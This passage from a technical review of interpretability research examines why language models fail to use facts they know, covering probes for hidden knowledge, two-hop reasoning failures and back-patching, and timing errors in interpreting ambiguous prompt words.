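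Late layers also correct mistakes. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes cases in which the middle layers favour the wrong answer and the late layers restore the right one. Reading the answer from an earlier layer would therefore repair some errors and create others. Even where it helped, it would skip a computation rather than run it earlier.

### Right answers that a model recognises but does not produce

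Researchers also read hidden states with trained classifiers, known as probes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used one to test whether models encode more facts than their outputs reveal. They defined knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

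The score can come from the model's output probabilities, which measures external knowledge, or from its hidden states, which measures internal knowledge. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal knowledge exceeds the best external score.

Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The model was most likely to generate "BMW". Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four were wrong, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model was more likely to generate the right answer in three of those pairs, so K was 3/8. K rose to 5/8 when the researchers asked the model whether each candidate was correct and ranked the candidates by the probability of "True". A probe on the hidden states ranked all eight pairs correctly.

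One study tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe was a linear classifier trained on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. Internal knowledge exceeded the best external measure by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, including a generation probability below 1% for the right answer, the share was 7.2%.

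Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the reference answer was always among the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%. Repeated sampling therefore missed much of the hidden knowledge, because the samples never included the right answer.

A probe can make knowledge look more hidden than it is. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one in about 96% of comparisons, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" also ranked them correctly in about 89%. The model's threshold for "yes" was too low, and raising it increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with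 eight billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared.

This explanation doesn't transfer directly to *Inside-Out*. A shift that raises the scores of all candidate answers to a question by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, and K depends only on the order. But another objection from Villuri and colleagues could apply. They found that when models generate free answers, ten visible features of the answer text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. A probe might similarly learn which kinds of answer tend to be right. Servedio et al. (2025) argue that earlier claims about truth in hidden states often relied on unrealistic synthetic data, but this is less of a concern for *Inside-Out* because the models generated most of the answers themselves.

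The *Inside-Out* probe also reads the model's hidden state after the model has processed both the question and a candidate answer. "Volvo Buses" is then in the input, available from the first layer, so the model only has to recognise it without retrieving it. By this report's definition, recognising an answer is weaker evidence of a stored fact than producing it unaided. The probe's result also can't show why the model failed to generate the answer, because the result could be the same whether the answer never formed, formed too late or was overridden.

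## Questions that chain two facts, and the first fact resolved too late

"The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is a two-hop question. The model has to identify the song's performer before it can look up that person's spouse. Biran and colleagues proposed that many two-hop failures happen because the first lookup finishes too late. Under this late-resolution hypothesis, the model identifies John Lennon, but only after passing the layers that could have looked up his spouse. Rival explanations are that the model identifies Lennon in time but can't use his name, or that it reaches its answers without it.

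### A worked example with six layers

Suppose a model has six layers and can look up a person's spouse only in layers 2 and 3. It identifies Lennon in layer 4, at the position of "Imagine". The word "spouse" comes earlier in the sentence, so the relation is already available at the position of "Imagine".

In a normal forward pass, layers 2 and 3 run the spouse lookup while the state still describes a song, so the lookup returns nothing useful. Layer 4 then writes "John Lennon" into the state, but layers 5 and 6 store no facts about spouses. The last position, "is", can read Lennon's name from layer 5 onwards, but its own layers 2 and 3 have already run by then, so the model gives a wrong name even though it has stored both facts.

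Back-patching saves the state at "Imagine" after layer 4, runs the same sentence again, and puts the saved state in place of the one after layer 1:

h′(Imagine, 1) = h(Imagine, 4)

| Layer | Normal pass | Pass with back-patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The state describes a song | The saved state, "John Lennon", replaces the output |
| 2–3 | The spouse lookup finds nothing | The spouse lookup finds Yoko Ono |
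| 4 | The state becomes "John Lennon" | The last position reads "Yoko Ono" |
| 5–6 | There are no spouse facts here, so the output is wrong | "Yoko Ono" becomes the output |

The repair works only if layers 2 and 3 can read a state that layer 4 wrote, and in a real model they may not be able to. A real model might also hold a second copy of the spouse fact in layer 5, in which case it would have answered correctly without the repair.

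### Back-patching in six language models

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A model can answer some of these without chaining two facts, for example by naming a famous spouse. To filter out such questions, the researchers gave each model two shortened versions of each one. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", these were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model. This left between 70,000 and 74,000 questions per model, from which they selected those the model got wrong despite getting each fact right on its own.

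They used Patchscopes and attention knockout to find when each step happened. When Llama 3 8B succeeded, the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, became readable at the end of the song title around layer 9 of 32. Information from there reached the last position in the prompt around layer 10, and the final answer became readable at that last position around layer 14. When the model failed, the bridge entity became readable around layer 12, but information had already moved to the last position around layer 7. The last position may therefore have received information about "Imagine" before the model had resolved it to John Lennon.

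Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B show the same reversal in their averages. But the test for whether information had moved was looser for the failures. Blocking attention counted as evidence of movement if it changed the text at all, whereas for the successes it had to make a correct answer wrong. Some of the apparent early movement may come from this difference.

Biran and colleagues then tried back-patching on the failures, once at the end of the song title and once at the last position. The table shows the share of failures this repaired and the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable.

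| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, successes | Bridge entity, failures | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

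The layers involved fit the hypothesis. In Llama 2 13B, successful patches at "Imagine" came mostly from the lower layers, where the model identifies the bridge entity. Successful patches at the last position usually moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one. Patches into the highest layers at "Imagine" never worked, as expected if the model needs several layers to finish the chain. However, any disturbance in an early layer also has more chances to change the output than one near the top.

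### Limits of the back-patching evidence

The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in only four of the six models, and in Llama 2 7B the difference was just 0.2 layers. In Pythia 6.9B it appeared half a layer earlier in failures, yet this model had the highest repair rate. If lateness were the main cause, back-patching should have helped this model least. The averages also exclude the 22–59% of cases in which Patchscopes could not read the bridge entity at all, a share that varied with the model and whether it had answered correctly.

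The repair rates are hard to interpret because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the pairs were independent, at least one would do so in 39% of cases (1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶). The pairs are far from independent, which makes accidental success rarer. But the right answer was often already close to being the model's top choice, so even a change that added no useful information might have put it first.

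Choosing the pair also requires knowing the right answer, so back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, as Biran and colleagues acknowledge. Under the same rule, back-patching "kept" all the originally correct answers because only one of the many pairs had to leave each answer unchanged.

Biran and colleagues don't report a control with random or unrelated states, which would show how many repairs are accidental. Massoli and colleagues ran a control of this kind in a looped transformer that answers ten-hop questions. They changed the part of a hidden state that encodes the current bridge entity to match another question's, and checked whether the model then gave that question's answer. For comparison, they made changes of the same size in random directions. In loops 2 to 5, the targeted changes succeeded 68–82 percentage points more often than the random ones. But in the first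 loop, the random changes produced the other question's answer in 51% of cases, so early patches can redirect an answer even when they don't target the bridge entity.

Some repairs may also come from extra processing, which the frozen version of back-patching would have ruled out. Without that version and a random control, the 32–66% range is just the share of failures that some form of rerouting can repair. Late resolution may account for only some of those repairs.

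### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The late-resolution hypothesis assumes that the model works through the chain in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this assumption on questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE, a benchmark that lists the intermediate facts behind each question. They examined cases where GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B correctly answered both the full question and a separate question about each fact in the chain. For each case, they compared the layer where the first bridge entity became readable at the subject with the layer where the final answer became readable at the last position.

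In Llama 3, among questions where both the answer and the bridge entity were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. This would not happen if the model resolved the facts strictly in order, because the answer depends on the bridge entity.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many entities related to the question at once, including some from later steps, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer. For a question about a performer's spouse, the early layers might recall several musicians' spouses before the model has identified the performer. On this account, a two-hop question fails because the early layers recall the answer too weakly or because the later layers don't select it. Back-patching would then help by strengthening the early recall, whether or not the bridge entity was resolved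 late.

The evidence for this reversed order is mixed. Patchscopes often produces noisy text from early layers, and common names such as countries can appear in it by chance. When Liu and colleagues removed descriptions unrelated to the question, the answer's average lead on four-hop questions in Llama 3 fell from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one filter and 0.2 with another. In GPT-J, the answer became readable, on average, after the first bridge entity for every question length.

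An answer that can be read from the hidden states also may not influence the output. Liu and colleagues disturbed the hidden states at different positions and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing early layers at the last few positions did more damage than disturbing the subject. It did much less damage in Llama 3, even though the answer most clearly came first in that model. The early answer in Llama 3 may therefore be mostly a by-product.

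These results come from successful answers, so they can't rule out late resolution as a cause of failures. A model might reach some answers by association and miss others because a chain of lookups ran too late. Liu and colleagues found that entities from later steps were readable less often in the failures, which both accounts predict.

### Upper layers that never learned the second fact

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. Using invented facts let them control how each one appeared in training. Every fact appeared on its own, but only 95% of the facts could also appear in two-hop training questions.

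The model's accuracy on new two-hop questions depended almost entirely on whether the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions. If both facts had, the model answered perfectly, and if only the second had, it answered more than 80% correctly. If the model had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy was close to zero, even though it had learned the fact.

Late resolution can't explain this difference. Each question consisted of an entity followed by two relations, and the model computed the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The causal mask prevents information about the second relation from reaching that position. For two questions with the same entity and first relation, the model therefore computes the bridge entity at the same layer, whether or not it answers correctly.

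Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers. The bridge entity could be read from the model's state by layer 5. For single facts, the answer had also formed by that layer and the upper layers only converted it into output, so a simple linear map could predict the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly. The map fitted two-hop questions much less well because the upper layers still had to look up the second fact.

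Attention knockout showed the same division between layers. Blocking the upper layers' access to the entity in a single-fact question had little effect on accuracy, but blocking their access to the bridge entity in a two-hop question reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Training on a single fact doesn't seem to make the upper layers learn it, because only two-hop training questions require them to look up a fact from an intermediate result.

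Two repairs support this explanation. In one, the researchers continued training layers 6 to 8 on the missing facts, presented as hidden states instead of words. This greatly improved two-hop accuracy without more two-hop examples of those facts. In the other, they turned the model into a looped transformer whose upper half reused the parameters of the lower half, so every fact was available in both halves. The looped model answered 97% of questions correctly when it had seen the second fact only in isolation, and 84% when it had seen both facts only in isolation. On natural-language questions based on Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. A Llama-style looped model scored 74% and 62%.

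In this account, as in the late-resolution hypothesis, the second lookup happens in layers that don't hold the necessary fact. But here the model doesn't identify the bridge entity unusually late. The six-layer model above would fail for the same reason even if it always identified Lennon at the normal time.

### A bridge entity in the wrong format

Looping gives a model access to every fact on each loop, but it doesn't completely solve the problem, which suggests that storage isn't the only cause. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a looped transformer that ran its block of layers twice, once for each hop, on two separate sets of 500 invented entities. The model learned all 10,000 single facts about both sets, but saw two-hop questions only about the first set in training. It correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first set and only 8.3% about the second.

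In both sets, the model resolved the bridge entity in time, assigning it a probability of almost 1 after the first loop. The model also knew the facts, since it could recall any single fact in one loop, and it still had a whole loop left.

The second loop received the bridge entity in the wrong form. During training on single facts, the block had learned to look up entities from their starting vectors, which represent words at the input. The hidden state after the first loop pointed in a rather different direction. Its cosine similarity to the bridge entity's starting vector was 0.33 in the first set and 0.27 in the second, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

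Fu and colleagues corrected the mismatch without retraining. Between the loops, they mixed the hidden state h with the starting vector of whichever entity b the model itself ranked highest:

h′ = (1 − α)h + α · Norm(e(b))

Here e(b) is the starting vector, Norm rescales it, and α sets how much of it to mix in. With α at 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with α at about 0.5, accuracy approached 100% on both sets. The change added no information and moved nothing to a different layer or position, so these were access failures rather than timing failures.

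Zhang and colleagues' looped models did much better than 8.3% without this correction, probably because their test was easier in one respect. They held back 5% of the facts, but the entities in those facts appeared in many two-hop training questions, so the model had practice using them as intermediate results. Its bridge states had a cosine similarity of 0.68 to the starting vectors, about twice as high as in Fu and colleagues' model.

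The architecture in *DiscoLoop* builds the correction into the model by converting each state's predicted words into starting vectors and adding them between loops. It reached nearly 100% on both sets, and about 95% on the second when the facts were English sentences. The benefit for ordinary language modelling was smaller. In models with 440 million parameters trained on web text and mathematics, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 49.3 to 50.5.

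Written reasoning makes a similar conversion, because the model reads its own words back in as ordinary starting vectors. It can therefore fix a format failure as well as a timing failure, so when it helps, we can't tell which failure the model had.

### Training that links the two facts directly

The mismatch between an entity as an output and the same entity as an input can also come from the training data. If a small model is trained on "Imagine → Lennon" and "Lennon → Ono", Lennon is an output in the first example and an input in the second, and nothing in the examples requires the model to treat the two as the same. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested this by patching in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. When they took the state that a GPT-2-style model had computed for the first fact and put it in place of the bridge entity in the second,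 the model could not produce the answer.

They then added examples, called an identity bridge, in which the model repeated each bridge entity, such as "Lennon → Lennon". In the simplest version of the task, with only one possible first relation, the model then answered two-hop questions with nearly perfect accuracy, although it had seen none in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose to nine.

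The improvement did not require the model to take two steps. Lin and colleagues reproduced it in a one-layer model where each input word adds a fixed set of scores for the possible answers, and the model chooses the answer with the highest total. Repetition teaches this model that the word "Lennon" should add high scores for both Lennon and Ono. "Imagine" must also add a high score for Lennon, and training favours solutions in which related words share a pattern of scores, so "Imagine" raises Ono's score somewhat too. The relation "spouse" raises the scores of all spouses, which gives Ono the highest total. Lin and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the model solves the simplest version of the task when trained with the repetition examples and fails without them.

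Such a direct link becomes less reliable when "Imagine" also has a producer, a record label and other connections that lead to different answers. This may explain why accuracy fell as relations were added. The larger GPT-2-style model's accuracy fell along with the one-layer model's, which suggests that it relied on similar links. With stronger regularisation, however, the larger model's internal states for the first fact moved closer to those for the bridge entity, and its accuracy on the harder versions improved.

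Some pretrained models seem to form direct links too. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned them on single facts, the models gave more probability to the correct two-hop answer even when the prompt left out the first relation. In one such prompt, "the novel" was born in a certain city, with no mention of its author. But pretrained models can already copy and repeat words, so they may have a smaller gap between output and input than models trained from scratch.

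### Experiments that separate the accounts

The four accounts predict different repairs.

| Account | Cause of the failure | What should repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Late resolution | The bridge entity appears after the layers that hold the second fact | Moving the same state to an earlier layer |
| Layer mismatch | The upper layers never learned to look up the second fact | Teaching them the fact, or letting them reuse the lower layers |
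| Format mismatch | The lookup can't use the state that holds the bridge entity | Converting the state without moving it |
| Recall and extraction | The early layers recall the answer too weakly, or later layers don't select it | Strengthening the answer's signal, even if the bridge entity stays the same |

The results on small models differ because the models differ. Storage was the obstacle in Zhang and colleagues' standard model, and format was the main obstacle in Fu and colleagues' looped one. In the ten-hop looped model, Massoli and colleagues found that bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain and that the model used them. When they replaced the component that encodes the current bridge entity with one from another question, the model gave that question's answer in 79–99% of cases. When the other question reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept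 its original answer in more than 99% of cases from the second loop on. Changing the bridge entity would have had little effect if this model mainly used direct links from subject to answer.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether the order of storage matters in larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on facts about fictional characters, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Training also included two-hop questions for 450 such pairs of facts. For another 243 pairs, it included only the single facts, and they tested the models on these pairs.

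All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they thought first, but they performed at chance when they answered directly. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability of the right city. It was about the same as the probability of a city taken from another question, so the models had apparently made no progress towards the answer.

Balesni and colleagues argue that order alone can't explain such a complete failure. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact would come before the second in about half of all pairs, so about half of the questions should succeed. Duplicate copies of facts would raise the success rate further. But this argument depends on facts being spread evenly. If both lookups use the same narrow band of layers, the first will almost always finish too late for the second, so close to 100% of the questions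 should fail.

A second experiment avoids this problem by forcing the order. Balesni and colleagues trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 on the first facts and only the middle-to-upper layers on the second. Direct answers remained close to chance, though the test is imperfect because the procedure also weakened the model's recall of single facts. Encouraging the bridge entity to appear by layer 10 of 32 didn't help either. The right order is therefore not enough. The result fits a format mismatch better than late resolution, since the upper layers may have held the second fact but been unable to look it up from the state the lower layers produced.

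The models succeeded when one of the two facts came from pretraining. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created that person's favourite language. The models also succeeded when two invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Chance performance on invented facts therefore doesn't mean that models can't chain facts at all. Fine-tuning on isolated facts seems to store them in a less usable way than pretraining does.

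None of these experiments establishes what causes the failures that Biran and colleagues collected in ordinary pretrained models. An experiment could test this by comparing three changes to the state in which the bridge entity first becomes readable. If converting the state's format at the same layer restored the answer, the problem would be the format. If only moving the state to an earlier layer worked, the problem would be timing. If using a random state worked equally well, the repair would be little evidence about the bridge entity. Researchers would have to choose the layer pair in advance to avoid making hundreds of attempts per question.

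### How well models chain facts in direct answering

Pretrained models can chain some facts much more reliably than others. But a model may also answer correctly without chaining, because it has read documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Testing it on a shortened question can miss this direct association, which may show up only with the full question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together. They also excluded answers that a model could guess from part of the question.

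They tested 41 models on the remaining questions and measured how often each model answered correctly when it knew both single facts. The best models answered more than 80% correctly when the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. They answered only about 6% correctly when the bridge entity was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in the year a person was born. When models thought before answering, they did much better, and their performance varied less between types of question.

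Only 166 of the 7,232 questions had a country as the bridge entity, so the country figure is based on a small sample. But the same models answered both types of question, so a general shortage of layers can't explain such a large difference. Yang and colleagues found that models more often formed a clear representation of the bridge entity in the types of question they answered well. Representations of years may form too late or too weakly for the second lookup, or models may have been trained less on looking up facts from a year.

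More recent models can also chain facts through numbers. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall that rubidium is number 37, and then that Roger Martin du Gard won the 1937 prize. A three-hop question might ask for the day of the month the winner was born. In a January 2026 test of direct answering, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each question as filler tokens, which have no useful content but give the model more positions to compute in. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

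| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, with filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions, and no model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4, so newer models have not always done better. Models released since then may do better. Gemini's score is also somewhat uncertain because its thinking can't be switched off. The test counted replies with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning could have gone unnoticed. Gemini's near-chance score on four-hop questions suggests that this was rare.

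Most errors on this test are access failures, at least for Opus 4.5. The model recalled 99.7% of the single facts and, with thinking, answered 96.8% of the chained questions correctly.

The gains from filler show that some of the failures have a different cause from the one in the six-layer example. In that example, extra positions after the question would not help, because each could read Lennon's name only from layer 5 onwards, above the layers that hold facts about spouses. Filler can help if the extra positions strengthen a weak recall, or if they identify the bridge entity at a lower layer because they can attend to the whole question, but it can't send a late result back to lower layers.

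Chaining was much easier when the facts were in the prompt. Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, when the prompt included tables of all the possible facts for each step and repeated both the question and the tables. The model therefore has enough layers for several dependent lookups in a single forward pass when it can copy the facts from the prompt. Looking them up in its parameters is harder, either because each fact is available only in certain layers or because those layers can't use an intermediate result in the form they receive it.

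## Words in the prompt read before they have been interpreted

In 2024, Lepori and colleagues proposed that language models make errors with words in the prompt that resemble race conditions in software. A race condition can occur when one process in an online shop updates a price while another prints an invoice. If the second process reads the price before the update finishes, the invoice shows the old price, even though each process worked correctly.

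In their example, John is going fishing and walks over to the bank, and the model is asked whether he can make an ATM transaction there. At the position of "bank", the model has to use "fishing" to work out that this is a river bank. At the positions of the question, it has to gather information from "bank" and form an answer. Both processes run through the layers in parallel, and at layer l the model can use only the state that "bank" had after layer l − 1 to update the question's positions. If it gathers most of this information in layers 5 to 10 but doesn't work out the meaning of "bank" until layer 15, it uses an undecided or wrong meaning and may answer yes.

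Lepori and colleagues found an error of this type in Google's Gemini in September 2024. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) reports a similar one from Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. The model advised against sandals when asked what a man with a fishing pole should wear at the bank, because a river bank is a poor place for them. It then said he would very likely find an ATM at this bank. The model sometimes answered correctly, and newer, more powerful models are much less prone to the error.

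### Short prompts with distracting sentences

To study such errors systematically, Lepori and colleagues made three datasets of short prompts. Each prompt contains a cue, a subject word and a yes/no question.

| Dataset | Example of a cue | Paired questions | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | "I am holding a fishing rod", followed by "I see a bank" | Is it a geographical feature? Is it a financial institution? | 120 |
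| Renamed capitals | Egypt has just renamed its capital from Cairo to Beirut | Is the capital named Beirut? Is it named Cairo? | 741 |
| Gender of professions | The soldier is somebody's grandfather | Is the soldier a man? Is the soldier a woman? | 240 |

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and a model that always answers yes scores zero.

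The researchers then added up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia before or after the cue. The main model was Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. Without these distractors, its accuracy was close to perfect, so it knew both meanings of the words and could use the cues. Its accuracy fell sharply on all three datasets as the researchers added distractors, even though the longest prompts had only about 100 to 200 tokens. Accuracy also varied with the position of the cue. In one arrangement of the renamed capitals, a single distractor lowered Gemma's accuracy to 49%. The researchers repeated the main tests on Llama 2 13B, which scored 35% with one distractor.

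To see what happened inside the models, Lepori and colleagues looked for arrangements with about 50% accuracy, so that an intervention could raise or lower the score. They found these for Gemma on ambiguous words and capitals. On professions, the arrangement they used was 85% accurate, which left little room for improvement.

### The critical window

The race conditions hypothesis is that the model brings information from the context into the question only during a certain range of layers, called the critical window, and that settling the meaning of "bank" after those layers doesn't change the answer.

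Three analyses of Gemma support this. Lepori and colleagues added up the attention that all later tokens paid to the subject word at each layer, and the total peaked in the middle layers. This evidence is only correlational, because attention to a word doesn't prove that the model uses the information there.

They also applied the logit lens to the last token and compared the scores for "yes" and "no". The scores for questions the model answered correctly looked the same as for the others until the middle layers, and clearly differed from about layer 20. Whatever the right answer was, "no" scored higher in the first half of the layers and "yes" scored higher in most of the second half. Until the last few layers, only the size of the gap between the two scores showed how the model would answer.

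In the third analysis, Lepori and colleagues blocked attention to either the distractors or the cue, five layers at a time. Blocking the distractors raised accuracy and blocking the cue lowered it, but both effects disappeared about halfway through the model. They saw the same pattern in Llama.

This shows when the model stops using the cue, but not how the cue reaches the answer, because the researchers hid the cue from every other token, including those of the question. The question's tokens could have taken information directly from "fishing" rather than through "bank". In that case, the meaning stored at "bank" would matter less.

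In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the window closed around layer 10 of 26, so the closing point seems to depend on the model's depth rather than on a fixed number of layers. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why deeper models use context better, since they have more layers to interpret a word before the window closes. However, two models from one family are weak evidence for such a trend.

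### When the model settles on a meaning

The other part of the hypothesis is that models fail because the subject word is still poorly interpreted when the question's tokens attend to it. Lepori and colleagues used Patchscopes to have Gemma describe its representation of each ambiguous word at every second layer, and another language model judged which meaning each description matched.

In one prompt, "bow" meant a ribbon. Gemma described it as a weapon at layers 0 and 6 and as a decorative knot at layer 8. In another case, "spring" meant a source of water. Gemma described it first as the Spring software framework, then as the season, and at layer 8 as water flowing out of the ground. When the prompt contained distractors, the right meaning tended to appear at later layers.

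Among the prompts with distractors, the right meaning also appeared less often when the model went on to answer wrongly. In some of these failures, it did not appear at any layer the researchers examined, even though they counted a word as correctly interpreted from the first layer where the description fitted, whether or not later descriptions did. These failures look like missing interpretations rather than late ones, and for them there is no correct state to move to an earlier layer.

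### Moving the interpretation to an earlier layer

Lepori and colleagues next changed the subject word's state directly, using cross-patching. They copied the state from a prompt without distractors to the same layer of the prompt with distractors, and this reliably raised accuracy on all three datasets. A well-interpreted word is therefore enough to correct many answers, which partly answers the objection that the question might bypass the word. But the copied state came from an easier prompt, so this doesn't show that the model could have interpreted the word correctly with the distractors present.

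Back-patching, the method that Biran and colleagues used on two-fact questions, avoids this problem because it takes a later state from the same prompt. It also raised accuracy on all three datasets, but the improvement might come from the copied state's second pass through some layers.

The frozen variant removes the extra processing. If the state comes from layer s and the researchers insert it at an earlier layer d, they also put it in place of the word's state at every layer in between:

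h′(bank, k) = h(bank, s) for every layer k from d to s

A hypothetical small model interprets "bank" as "river bank" in layer 6, but the question's tokens attend to the word in layers 3 to 5. The table shows the state at "bank" after each layer.

| Layer | Normal run | Back-patching | Frozen back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2 | Undecided | "River bank", copied from layer 6 | "River bank", copied from layer 6 |
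| 3–5 | Undecided | The copy, changed by each layer | The same copy, unchanged |
| 6 | "River bank" | The copy, changed again | The same copy, unchanged |

In both patched runs, the question's tokens get the "river bank" meaning when they attend to the word. Only the frozen run rules out any improvement to the copy by layers 3 to 6. Ordinary back-patching and the frozen variant raised accuracy by similar amounts. If the benefit came from the second round of processing, only ordinary back-patching would have worked. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the order of the steps matters, not the extra computation.

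In Gemma, the two methods gave nearly the same results for most pairs of layers, but the frozen variant did worse when the researchers inserted the state at layer 2 or 4. Extra processing seems to help there, perhaps because a late state is not in a form that the earliest layers can use.

Freezing also can't remove every kind of extra computation. If a state from layer 24 of Gemma replaces the one after layer 8, the question can use it from layer 9 on, with 34 layers still to come. The longest chain of steps behind the answer then grows from 42 layers to 58. Any result that arrives earlier leaves more layers to use it, so this gain can't be separated from the change in timing. But more processing does not automatically help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* that simply running a block of middle layers again usually makes an existing model worse.

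### How many of the errors are timing failures

For ambiguous words, back-patching raised Gemma's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points from a baseline of 50%, so it repaired at least three-fifths of the failures. But Lepori and colleagues searched over pairs of layers separately for each pair of questions, and counted a success if any pair of layers worked. When they applied the same pair of layers to all the questions, many pairs produced modest gains, but none produced a gain that large.

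They read this as a sign that different questions need different layers, but some of the repairs could also have been lucky. The paired questions make luck less likely, because "bank" has the same state in both prompts up to the question. One patched state therefore has to produce "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so a general push towards "yes" would not count as a repair.

As another check for luck, the researchers added random noise to the word's state, with a standard deviation of 1% or 5% of its values. They made about 210 attempts at different layers for each pair of questions, and one success was again enough. This raised accuracy only slightly, far less than any of the patching methods did.

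But the noise was small, while back-patching can change a state a great deal. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Write Back the Δ* that neighbouring layers of a small Gemma 3 model have very similar states, but that the differences add up over many layers. A stricter control would insert the late state of an unrelated word, or make a random change as large as the one from back-patching. Random changes of matching size had a large effect in the first loop of Massoli and colleagues' looped model.

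Three-fifths is thus closer to an upper estimate of the share of errors in this test that timing explains. The test deliberately exaggerates the problem by inserting random Wikipedia sentences into questions, which people rarely do. It also used models with 2 to 13 billion parameters that are now more than two years old. No one can yet use the repair in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which word the model has misread and which layers to patch.

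### Evidence from images and copying tasks

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments on ambiguous words. The closest extension is *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), which tested three models that accept both images and text. Each of the five tasks had an image version and a text version, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The models usually did better with text. The states at the image positions gradually became more similar to those for the equivalent text, but mostly in later layers, after later positions had already read them.

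Nikankin and colleagues copied the late image states into earlier layers. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. They chose one pair of layers for each task instead of one for each question, so the gain is much less likely to come from lucky repairs. They also applied back-patching to the text prompts, where no such delay should exist, and the gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. Extra computation alone would probably have helped both about equally.

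The benefit was smallest, at 0.3 to 2.4 points, for questions that require recalling facts about a pictured person or landmark. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that these questions may need better processing at the question's token positions, where the model has to identify the person or landmark.

*Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports contrary results. Copying image states from early or middle layers into later ones improved performance, which suggests that image states are usable early. In Qwen2-VL-2B, moving image states from layers 2–4 to layers 25–27 barely changed the output, while doing the same with text states severely disrupted it.

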